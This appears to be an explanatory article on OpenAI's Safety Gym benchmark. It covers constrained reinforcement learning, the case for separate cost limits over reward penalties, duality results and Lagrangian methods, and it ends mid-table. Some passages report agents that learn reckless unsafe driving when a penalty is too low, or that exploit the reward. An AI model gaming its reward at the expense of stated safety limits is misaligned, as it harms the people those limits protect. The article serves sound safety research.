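# Safety Gym: safety as a separate cost constraint, and the Lagrangian baselines

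## What is Safety Gym, and what problem was it built to measure?

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks, with tools for building more, that the AI company OpenAI released on 21 November 2019. Researchers use it to measure how well a learning program can do a job while staying clear of things it should not touch. In each task, a robot moves around a floor towards a goal. The simulation returns a reward for progress on the job and a separate cost that records whether the robot has just done something unsafe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They proposed that the field adopt the separation of reward and cost as its standard way of stating safety requirements, and they ran several existing algorithms on the tasks as baselines for later work.

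### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent receives an observation (for a robot, its sensor readings), takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a stopping point, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

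Reinforcement learning (RL) suits problems where scoring behaviour is easier than specifying the right behaviour in advance, but the agent learns which actions are bad largely by taking them. This is harmless in a simulator, and most of RL's successes up to 2019, including Go, StarCraft and Dota, came from settings where a mistake wasted only computing time. Ray and colleagues expected that developers would increasingly have to train agents in the real world, and let them make mistakes there, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate well.

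OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby. The safe exploration problem is how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm along the way. A barrier around the arm, or a switch that cuts the power when someone comes close, is an easy solution in the factory, but such measures do not work for systems that operate in many different conditions. A self-driving car cannot be fenced off from traffic, and a barrier would not stop a recommender system from showing its users psychologically harmful material, another case that Ray and colleagues list.

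All of the harm can happen during training. A robot arm that strikes a dozen people while learning may well end up with a policy that never strikes anyone, and it would get a perfect score if only that final policy were tested.

Researchers had worked on the problem for years before 2019, but each group tended to use its own environments and scoring, which made methods hard to compare. The small grid worlds for AI safety problems that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017 included only one environment for safe exploration. Safety Gym was meant to fill this gap. Because it is a simulator, mistakes do no real damage, so researchers can let an agent run for ten million steps and count how often it misbehaves.

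### The constrained Markov decision process

Counting unsafe events is only useful with some agreement on how many are too many. Ray and colleagues took their formal definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an RL problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. The constrained version (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions c_1, …, c_k, separate from the reward, and a limit d_i for each of them. The problem is then:

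maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, k

J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_ci(π) is the expected return computed with the cost c_i in place of the reward. The feasible set contains the policies that keep every expected cost within its limit. The solution is the policy in this set with the highest J_r(π), so a high reward cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

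Each symbol has a plain counterpart in a Safety Gym task. The policy π is a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The reward pays for progress on the task, such as getting nearer to a goal. Each cost c_i belongs to a kind of unsafe event, such as driving into a forbidden area, and d_i is a number that a person picks. In their own experiments Ray and colleagues folded all unsafe events into a single cost, so k = 1, and they summed it without discounting later steps:

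J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

The subscripts in this line count time steps. Since the cost at each step is either 0 or 1, J_c is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode. They set d = 25 and ran episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to be unsafe in 2.5% of steps on average.

The limit applies to an average, so an agent that alternates between episodes with no unsafe steps and episodes with 50 meets it exactly. Within the same framework, a designer can instead set a stricter limit on the probability that an episode's total cost passes some level, on the expected total over the worst few per cent of outcomes, or on the expected cost in each state separately. Safety Gym does not rule out any of these, but its published baselines use the plain average.

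This definition also doesn't fully match the problem it is supposed to capture. A CMDP defines which policy is best, but it doesn't cover the policies the agent goes through while learning, which is when exploration causes harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, so they track the cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the final policy.

### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

The suite runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and comes with three robots. Point is confined to a flat plane and has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back, so even driving straight requires coordinating both motors. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. Its designers made it stable enough that it should stay upright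 and move around a little under random motor commands.

Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot has to reach a marked circle. In Button, it has to press whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it has to push a box into the goal circle. When the robot succeeds, the environment picks a new goal and leaves everything else where it is, and the episode continues until time runs out.

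The tasks test safety because they are cluttered with unsafe elements. The suite has five kinds, which the benchmark uses as follows.

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost | Where the benchmark counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Flat circles on the floor that offer no physical resistance | Entering one | All tasks, levels 1 and 2 |
| Vases | Small blocks that stand for fragile objects | Touching or moving one | Goal, level 2 |
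| Pillars | Rigid, immovable obstacles | Touching one | Push, level 2 |
| Buttons | Small fixed spheres | Pressing one that is not the current goal | Button, levels 1 and 2 |
| Gremlins | Objects that keep moving | Contact with one | Button, levels 1 and 2 |

The obstacles are deliberately different. A pillar stops a robot that runs into it, a hazard does not slow it, and a gremlin may approach from the side. A button that the robot must avoid now may be the one it has to press a moment later.

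Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, of which the 18 at levels 1 and 2 have constraints. The 9 at level 0 are for debugging. If an agent cannot do the task without unsafe elements present, we learn little about safety from its failure at a higher level.

The environment also generates a new layout at the start of every episode, placing objects at random and resampling whenever two are too close together. With a fixed layout, an agent could memorise one safe route and repeat it, which Ray and colleagues saw as a weakness of many earlier RL benchmarks. Random layouts require the agent to learn a more general way to steer around circles and blocks.

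### One step of PointGoal1

PointGoal1, which puts the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1, is among the simplest constrained environments. It contains eight hazards, one vase and a goal, according to the *Goal* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the suite that has since taken over these tasks.

At the start of each step, the agent receives readings from the robot's own motion sensors, including an accelerometer and a gyroscope. It also receives three rings of simulated lidar, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. (Real lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) Each ring divides the circle around the robot into 16 equal sectors and returns one number between 0 and 1 per sector, so the three rings give 48 numbers in all. The number is 0 if no object of that kind is within range in that direction, and it rises as the nearest one gets closer. By default the simulator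 computes these values from the objects' known positions instead of tracing rays, so a hazard behind the vase still registers. The readings don't indicate which objects are dangerous. At this level hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost signal, and the agent can learn only from that signal that the hazards are dangerous and the vase is not.

The agent answers with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. The simulator moves the world forward a fraction and works out the reward:

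r_t = (D_last − D_now) β

D_last and D_now are the robot's distances from the goal before and after the step, and β is a scaling factor that defaults to 1 in *engine.py*, the original suite's main source file. A robot that moves from 1.50 to 1.48 units from the goal therefore gets a reward of 0.02. The robot loses reward for moving away from the goal and gets an extra bonus for reaching it.

This formula doesn't depend on hazards. If those 0.02 units took the robot into a hazard circle, the reward would still be 0.02, and the step would have a cost of 1, returned separately. Safety Gym shares the interface of OpenAI's earlier Gym library, whose environments return four things after each action: the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary called `info` for additional data. Safety Gym puts its costs in `info`. In an environment with only hazard costs,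 a step outside any hazard would return `{'cost_hazards': 0.0, 'cost': 0.0}`, and both values would be 1 for a step inside one. An ordinary RL algorithm trains on the reward and ignores `info`, so it runs on Safety Gym without changes but learns nothing about the hazards.

Such an algorithm also has a reason to drive through hazards. The distance rewards on the way to a goal add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a detour around a hazard earns exactly as much distance reward as the straight line through it. But the detour takes longer, and with 1,000 steps per episode, that leaves time for fewer goals and fewer bonuses.

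### What the environment leaves to the user

`info` holds a cost for each kind of event and an aggregate cost, which the baselines use. In the benchmark environments, the aggregate cost is either 0 or 1. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to the company's RL software, notes that any positive cost becomes 1. A robot that enters a hazard and knocks a vase in the same step therefore incurs the same cost as one that only clips the hazard's edge.

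The signal therefore measures how long the robot spends in unsafe contact, not how bad the contact is. Driving slowly through one hazard for 25 steps uses up the whole allowance of the 2019 experiments, while 20 separate one-step collisions with vases would stay within it. The tools for building environments also let users make the aggregate a plain sum.

The environments supply a cost at every step but don't set the limit of 25. Ray and colleagues treat the form of the constraint (an average, a probability, a worst case) as part of the algorithm, and the limit as a decision for the human designer. This division is sensible for a benchmark because it lets one set of tasks serve many definitions of acceptable risk, but it requires someone to know before training starts how many unsafe steps are tolerable.

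OpenAI no longer develops the suite. The project's README, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives its status as "Archive" and tells users to expect no updates. The original code is also troublesome to install because it depends on mujoco-py, a Python library for controlling MuJoCo whose support ended after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, moved the tasks to current software. Their suite keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and adds more of both. As Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page shows, each step now returns the cost as a separate value alongside the reward, instead of inside `info`. PointGoal1 has become SafetyPointGoal1, but scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable because Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car models to stop them from oscillating.

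## Why write safety as a separate cost and not as a penalty in the reward?

A designer who wants a robot to stay out of hazard circles does not strictly need a second signal. She can subtract something from the reward at every unsafe step and train an ordinary RL algorithm on

r_t − β c_t

Here β is a fixed weight on cost, set before training. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes penalties of this kind as common practice in RL, with their size set only by rule of thumb.

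Ray and colleagues argued against penalizing cost in the reward with a weight chosen by the designer. They wanted the designer to state the largest acceptable expected cost, d, and let the algorithm set the weight. They were recommending a way to state the problem, and made clear that they were not advocating any specific algorithm for solving it. The Lagrangian methods they later tested also subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, but during training they raise the multiple while cost is over the limit and lower it while cost is under. Both approaches therefore put a weight on cost, and the disagreement is about whether a person should have to choose it.

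### OpenAI's case for limits

To make a system safe, engineers reduce or avoid harm by keeping the system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Ray and colleagues say that systems safety standards, including NASA's, are built on this view. A cost with a limit has the same form because it sets a condition the system has to meet, whereas enough reward will outweigh a penalty.

This is a fairly weak reason on its own. A designer could agree that safety requirements are conditions and still use a penalty to meet them, much as a city uses fines to keep drivers under the speed limit. The case against penalties therefore depends on whether they are a good way to meet those conditions.

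Ray and colleagues say a penalty in the reward is not an adequate substitute for a separate cost, because the designer cannot work out the right penalty from the level of safety she wants, or check her choice before she runs the algorithm. Suppose she will accept 25 unsafe steps per episode. To turn this into a penalty β for each unsafe step, she would need to know how much reward an unsafe step brings in, which depends on policies that nobody has trained yet. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if β is too low, and may fail to learn anything if it is too high.

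OpenAI's release post makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy, and OpenAI reports having seen this in agents trained without constraints. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

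There is a further reason to prefer picking the rate, which is that it has a meaning outside the training run. The designer can compare a number of collisions per thousand trips with the record of human drivers, or with what a regulator allows. A fine of 3 means nothing until we know the scale of the rewards. If someone doubles every reward, the same fine deters half as much, while the collision rate means what it did before. (Whether the designer knows which rate to pick is a separate problem.)

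Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training. An agent trained with a given β can still do harm while learning, even if its final policy is harmless. This is true, but the same objection applies to the CMDP definition. Their remedy is to state safety as a constraint and also to keep to that constraint while exploring. The objection therefore supports constraints only if some algorithm can hold cost near the limit while it learns.

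The last consideration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is why the paper chooses constrained RL over multi-objective RL, where the agent has several objectives and none of them has a limit. In the paper's view, its reasons for keeping task and safety separate apply equally well to multi-objective RL, but the limit d in a constrained problem marks the saturation point, and the multi-objective formulation has no standard equivalent. A fixed penalty doesn't have one either, because it subtracts the same β for the fifth unsafe step of an episode as for the fiftieth.

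How convincing this argument is depends on the cost. A motor rated for 90 degrees is not usefully safer at 60 than at 70, so a limit describes the requirement well. For collisions with people, it is hard to see why, under a limit of 25, the 24th should matter less than the 26th. The benchmark's scoring partly accounts for this. When two agents both meet the limit and earn equal returns, Ray and colleagues give the higher rank to the one with the lower cost rate over training. Unsafe steps below the limit therefore still count against an agent in the ranking, although they don't count in the problem it is trained to solve.

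Ray and colleagues also reject two other kinds of definition. Some researchers keep a single fixed reward and define safety through the return, for instance by requiring that it never falls during training, that it doesn't vary much, or that it stays above some minimum. Ray and colleagues object that these definitions don't separate doing the job from doing it safely. Others call an agent safe if it can always get back to the states it has left. This can be a good rule of thumb in robotics, but it forbids good irreversible actions, such as welding, along with bad ones. It would also miss the most common danger in Safety Gym, because a robot that drives into a hazard circle can drive out again.

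### The fixed-penalty experiment

Ray and colleagues cite three earlier papers as evidence that penalties are hard to set. One is *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. It introduced the algorithm of the same name (CPO), which tries to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update, and compared it with fixed penalties on a task called Ant-Circle.

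The ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and its task is to run around a circle of radius 10. Its reward at each step is

R = v · (−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − 10|)

where (x, y) is its position and v its velocity. The top of the fraction is large when the ant moves quickly around the centre, and the bottom grows as it strays from the circle. The safe region is a strip that reaches only 3 units to either side of the centre line, so a robot that runs the full circle spends much of its time outside. Each step outside costs 1. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the limit is 10.

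Both methods worked with a padded version of this cost, which Achiam and colleagues wrote C⁺. To the actual cost it adds the probability, as estimated by a small neural network, that the ant will enter an unsafe state within the next 20 steps. The fixed-penalty agents trained on R − βC⁺ with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard RL algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. (The 2017 paper prints a plus sign in this formula. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, repeats the experiment with the minus sign that a penalty needs.)

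Achiam and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5 and 50. With a penalty of 1, the ant learned to maximise its reward but incurred massive costs. With a penalty of 5, it learned to minimise cost but never learned to earn any reward. A penalty of 50 discourages cost ten times as strongly as a penalty of 5. CPO, which recalculates the weight on cost at every update, brought the cost close to the limit and still earned reward.

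This is good evidence that the outcome can be very sensitive to the penalty. But Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, so a patient designer might still have found a fixed penalty in that range that worked. She could not have checked a value without a full training run, and on a physical robot each penalty that was too low would have meant another run with massive costs.

The failure at 5 also looks like a failure to learn rather than a bad trade-off. An ant that has not yet learned to run gets little reward for moving and is penalized heavily for leaving the strip, so the easiest way to improve its score is to stop moving. A penalty that would suit an ant that already runs well can therefore prevent an untrained ant from learning to run.

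The right weight also changes as the agent improves, but a designer with a fixed penalty has to choose one weight for all of training. In the same paper, Achiam and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the weight gradually. On Ant-Circle, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350. Then the ant learned to run, which made it much easier to get reward by leaving the strip, and the cost rose sharply before the method had increased the weight enough to prevent it.

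### Fast and slow driving

An example with invented numbers shows that tuning alone does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a delivery car has only two ways to drive for an episode: fast, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or slow, with a return of 4 and a cost of 10. The cost limit is 25, as in the 2019 experiments.

The car may also choose at random at the start of each episode. If it drives fast with probability p, its expected cost and return are:

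J_c = 50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p

J_r = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

The limit requires 10 + 40p ≤ 25, so p can be at most 0.375. The return grows with p, so the best policy within the limit drives fast 37.5% of the time and gets a return of 6.25.

Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty β. Fast driving scores 10 − 50β and slow driving scores 4 − 10β.

| Penalty β | Score for fast | Score for slow | Best policy | Its cost | Its return |
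|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Always fast | 50 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 3 | Always fast | 50 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Any mixture | 10 to 50 | 4 to 10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2 | Always slow | 10 | 4 |
| 1.00 | −40 | −6 | Always slow | 10 | 4 |

If the penalty is below the critical value of 0.15, the car always drives fast and incurs twice the permitted cost. If it is above 0.15, the car always drives slowly and earns over a third less return than it could within the limit. At exactly 0.15, driving fast, driving slowly and every mixture of the two have the same penalized return of 2.5. The designer wants the mixture with 37.5% fast driving, which earns the most return within the limit, but even this penalty gives the car no reason to choose that mixture over always driving fast.

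The example also shows why there is no invertible map from penalties to safety levels: very different safety requirements can correspond to the same penalty. With a limit of 15 the best policy drives fast 12.5% of the time, and with a limit of 45 it drives fast 87.5% of the time. Yet the critical penalty is 0.15 in both cases, as it is for every limit strictly between 10 and 50.

The penalty needed to keep the car slow also depends on the reward, as in OpenAI's example of the car and its fines. If fast driving earned 16 instead of 10, the critical penalty would double to 0.3. A penalty of 0.2, which was enough to keep the car slow before, would now let it drive fast all the time. The cost limit of 25 would still allow fast driving in 37.5% of episodes, because the limit doesn't depend on the reward.

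A fixed penalty can work if the car has more options, such as a medium speed with a return of 8 and a cost of 25. Medium driving beats fast driving for any β above 0.08 and slow driving for any β below about 0.27, so any penalty between those values selects it. It is also the best policy within the cost limit, so the penalty works here without having to be exact. But this depends on medium driving having a high enough return. If its return were only 6, the mixture of fast and slow driving would have a higher return at the same cost, and no fixed penalty would make medium driving the best choice.

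A Safety Gym robot has a continuous range of ways to move, so it may often be closer to the easier case, where a suitable penalty exists and the designer has to search for it. The designer still couldn't calculate the range from 0.08 to 0.27 without knowing the returns and costs of all three ways of driving, which training is supposed to determine.

### What duality theory adds

There is a mathematical result that seems at first to favour penalties. To state it, we combine return and cost into one function, the Lagrangian, with a weight λ ≥ 0:

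L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

For a given λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is the same as training with a fixed penalty of λ. A policy that meets the limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its return. The maximum of L, written D(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best return available within the limit, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In many optimisation problems even the lowest bound is above the true optimum, and the difference is the duality gap.

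Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that for constrained RL the gap is zero. They assume bounded rewards and costs, and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare, which mathematicians call Slater's condition. The car illustrates the result:

D(λ) = max(10 − 25λ, 4 + 15λ)

The bound is 10 at λ = 0, falls to 6.25 at the critical penalty, λ = 0.15, and then rises. This minimum equals the return of the best policy within the limit.

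The result is not obvious, because return is a non-convex function of the policy. The proof avoids this difficulty by describing each policy through its occupation measure, which records how much (discounted) time the policy spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure, and the average of two policies' measures is itself the measure of some policy. So if one policy suits a strict limit and another suits a loose one, some policy has their average cost and average return. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning each extra unit of allowed cost adds no more return than the unit before it. For the car, each extra unit between 10 and 50 adds exactly 0.15 to the return, which is also the critical penalty.

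The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that this limitation matters little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy to within an error of ε, the occupation measures differ by at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how closely the network can match any policy.

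Paternain and colleagues agree that, with a zero duality gap, penalties and limits produce the same set of best trade-offs between return and cost. But they add that the relationship between a particular penalty and a particular limit is not simple, that tuning penalties can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself, and that limits are often much simpler to specify. So their theorem supports OpenAI's argument more than it undermines it.

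The car example also shows a second problem: a zero gap gives the right return but not necessarily the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) analyzed the general case in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Every policy that solves the constrained problem maximizes the penalized reward at the critical weights, but policies that violate the limits may maximize it too.

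In their example, an agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and a third in region 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in region 0. From region 0 it must move to one of the others, and from either of those it can stay or go back. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each region a third of the time. Suppose the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each step in region 0, and fixed rewards λ₁ and λ₂ for steps in regions 1 and 2. No choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in region 0, which leaves too little for the other two. If either is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the highest reward. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

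Calvo-Fullana and colleagues think such cases are common because constrained problems often need a random policy to do as well as possible, while an ordinary Markov decision process always has a non-random optimal policy. So whenever the constrained solution is random, some non-random policy must tie with it at the critical weights.

This problem also affects methods that adjust λ, because at each moment they too use a particular penalty. In the driving example, λ would hover around 0.15. Just below that value, the car would learn to drive fast, the cost would go over the limit, λ would rise, and the car would switch to driving slowly until λ fell again. Over a long run, it would spend three eighths of its time driving fast, with an average cost of 25. But if the designer stopped training and kept the car's current policy, she could easily get one with a cost of 50.

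Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that always uses a best policy for the current weights and keeps updating them will meet every limit in the long run. Its average return falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks as the updates get smaller. Their remedy is to give the policy the weights as an extra input and keep updating them after training, while the agent is in use. They tested this on a larger version of the task, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

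So a limit lets the designer state clearly what she wants, but it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will produce a single policy that does it. The zero duality gap also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through an example in which the probability of a transition is known only to lie between two bounds. The gap is zero when the bounds coincide, but it can be positive when they differ. Training a robot in a simulator that only approximates the real world involves roughly the same kind of uncertainty.

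### When a large penalty is enough

So far the limit has allowed some unsafe behaviour. Many real requirements allow none, and for these the case for penalties is much better.

Massiani and colleagues study systems with a set of failure states that must never occur, such as a robot lying on the floor. An agent must also avoid states that make failure inevitable, such as a car moving at full speed a metre from a wall. They therefore work with the viability kernel, the set of all states from which it is still possible to avoid failure forever. They ask when an agent that receives a penalty p for failing will stay inside this set and also do its task as well as the ban on failure allows.

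They answer that, under mild assumptions about a system without randomness, some finite penalty always achieves both, and so does any larger one. The designer doesn't have to find an exact value, because setting the penalty higher than necessary does not harm the optimal policy.

We can see why by giving the car a third option, creeping along, with a return of 2 and a cost of 0, and lowering the limit to 0. Creeping is then the only permitted policy. It scores 2 whatever the penalty β, because its cost is 0. Slow driving scores 4 − 10β, which is below 2 when β is above 0.2, and fast driving stops being the best option at a lower β. So any penalty above 0.2, even 1,000, gives the right policy.

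A large enough penalty works when the limit equals the lowest cost the car can achieve. With a limit of 10 in the original example, any penalty above 0.15 would make the car drive slowly, as it should. A penalty can push behaviour to the end of the range, but it often can't hold it at a point in the middle. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues also doesn't cover a limit of zero, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and costs in Safety Gym are never negative.

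This weakens one part of OpenAI's argument. The designer doesn't need an exact map from safety level to penalty if any sufficiently large number will do. But she still needs to know how large is sufficient, and Massiani and colleagues concede that the minimum is often impossible to compute. They also warn that in practice a very large penalty may cause poor exploration or make the problem numerically hard to solve, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. The ant that never learned to earn any reward at a penalty of 5 shows what can go wrong, although its limit was not zero. Their result also doesn't resolve the objection about training, because it describes the optimal policy and not the mistakes an agent makes before reaching it.

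Massiani and colleagues say their theory helps explain why penalty methods did better than CPO on Safety Gym. That result gives little support to fixed penalties, though, because the penalty methods OpenAI tested were Lagrangian ones, which adjust the penalty weight, and the cost limit was 25.

Randomness makes a limit of zero harder to use. On a real road even a careful driver has some chance of a collision, and the only policy with no risk may be to stay parked. A designer who wants the car to go anywhere has to accept a small positive risk, which again means aiming for a point in the middle of the range. The Safety Gym paper opens with the requirement that robots never injure people while exploring, which a large penalty can express, but its experiments allow 25 unsafe steps per episode, which calls for a limit.

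### The reward hypothesis

The more general question behind the dispute is whether a single reward can express everything a designer might want. The reward hypothesis, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's RL textbook, is that reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Ray and colleagues use it to argue that if reward functions are that expressive, the cost functions in their own method, which have the same mathematical form, should be able to describe a vast range of unacceptable behaviour.

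If one reward function can describe every goal, it should also be able to describe doing a job safely, so a separate cost is unnecessary in principle. Ray and colleagues can reply that their complaint is practical, because the right reward may exist but the designer has no way to find it before training.

In the driving example, no reward that depends only on whether the car drives fast or slowly can make driving fast 37.5% of the time the unique best policy, even if the reward doesn't have the form r − βc. If one speed gets a higher reward, the best policy is to always drive at that speed. If both get the same reward, all policies are equally good. A cost and a limit, however, can easily specify the 37.5% policy.

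A defender of the hypothesis can answer by letting the reward depend on more information. If the car can observe how many episodes it has driven, the designer can reward it for driving fast on three of every eight and slowly on the rest. The average cost is then 25 and the average return 6.25, as required. But she could write this reward only because she had already solved the problem and knew the answer was three in eight. Adding the episode's running total of unsafe steps would be more practical. The designer could then penalise only the steps after the 25th, so the reward would stop favouring safer driving once an episode had 25 unsafe steps or fewer. But this discourages every episode from going over 25, which is stricter than the original limit on the average.

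The other answer is to question the goal. In expected-utility theory, a person never strictly prefers a lottery over two options to both of the options. The designer in the example does, because she rejects fast driving as too dangerous and prefers the mixture to driving slowly. Someone who thinks that safety and delivery speed each have a definite worth will find this odd, and will say that she should decide how much return she would give up to avoid a unit of cost and use that number as the penalty. If the number is below 0.15, the car should then always drive fast, and if it is above 0.15, the car should never drive fast.

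That position is consistent, and it removes much of the case for limits when the designer knows how to weigh an accident against performance. It fits less well when a regulator or safety standard sets the limit and the designer's task is to get the best performance the rule permits. She may not know how to weigh one more unsafe step against performance, and with a limit she doesn't need to.

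## How do the Lagrangian methods and CPO enforce a cost limit?

If the designer supplies a cost limit instead of a weight on cost, the algorithm has to find the weight. The Lagrangian methods raise or lower it after each batch of experience, while CPO solves for it at every update. Ray and colleagues built their Lagrangian methods on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard RL algorithms that ignore cost. CPO is a modified version of TRPO.

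### What TRPO and PPO do at an update

Both algorithms alternate between collecting data and changing the policy. The agent runs its current policy, π_k, for a batch of steps, and the algorithm works out which actions led to more reward than usual. It measures this with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π_k. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π_k after that. If a robot can expect 12 more units of reward from its current state, and turning left would raise this to 12.5, the left turn has an advantage of Q − V = 0.5. The advantage averages zero over the actions π_k would choose. A second neural network, trained alongside the policy, estimates V.

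TRPO looks for the new policy with the highest average advantage, but restricts how far it can move from the old one:

maximise E[A(s, a)] over π, subject to average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The states in this average come from the batch, and the actions come from the new policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A policy for continuous motor commands usually outputs a mean for each command and adds random noise to it. With one command and a fixed amount of noise, a limit of δ = 0.01 lets the mean shift by about 0.14 standard deviations. The limit is needed because the batch contains only states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the estimated advantages may be useless. Achiam and colleagues note that a bad update can make a neural network policy's performance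 collapse.

PPO serves the same purpose with simpler arithmetic. It takes several gradient steps on one batch, and for each recorded action it tracks the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. Once this ratio has risen far enough for an action with positive advantage, or fallen far enough for one with negative advantage, moving it further doesn't improve the score that PPO maximises. With a cut-off of 0.1, for example, raising the probability of a good action from 0.30 improves the score only until the probability reaches 0.33. Ray and colleagues' version of PPO also stops the gradient steps early if the average KL divergence from the old policy grows too large.

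### The Lagrangian loop

With the Lagrangian L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) as before, Ray and colleagues describe the Lagrangian methods as solving

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

We can read this as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, she can make L as low as she likes by raising λ. If the cost is below the limit, her best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. So the best policy against her has the highest return within the limit, which makes it the solution to the original constrained problem.

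Nobody can solve this game exactly for a neural network, so the methods take small steps for both players. The policy moves uphill on L and λ moves downhill. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), which gives the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. The weight rises in proportion to the excess cost, falls in proportion to the unused allowance, and never goes below zero.

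Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the whole loop, which in outline is:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_c.
3. Update λ with the rule above.
4. Update two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, and use them to estimate a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c.
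5. Update the policy with PPO or TRPO, using (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ) as the advantage.

The Lagrangian methods use two value networks because λ keeps changing. Some earlier methods trained a single network to predict the penalised return, but Achiam points out that its predictions may lag when λ changes quickly. Separate networks avoid this problem because λ isn't part of what either one predicts.

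Dividing the objective by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best, but it keeps the policy step from getting too large when λ is large. The weights on reward and cost then add up to 1. At λ = 0 the update depends only on reward, at λ = 1 it weighs reward and cost equally, and at λ = 9 cost has 90% of the weight.

Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps, in batches of 30,000 steps (30 episodes). At one update per batch, the weight λ changes only about 333 times during training, each time based on 30 episodes.

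### A run with the delivery car

The earlier delivery car example, with its cost limit of 25, shows how the λ rule works over time. Let η = 0.002 and let λ start at 0. A fast episode has a cost of 50, so it raises λ by 0.002 × (50 − 25) = 0.05. A slow episode has a cost of 10, so it lowers λ by 0.002 × (25 − 10) = 0.03. Suppose the car drives in whichever way scores better at the current λ, which is fast below 0.15 and slow above it, and drives slowly at 0.15, where the two tie.

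| Episode | λ before | Driving | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Fast | 50 | 0.05 |
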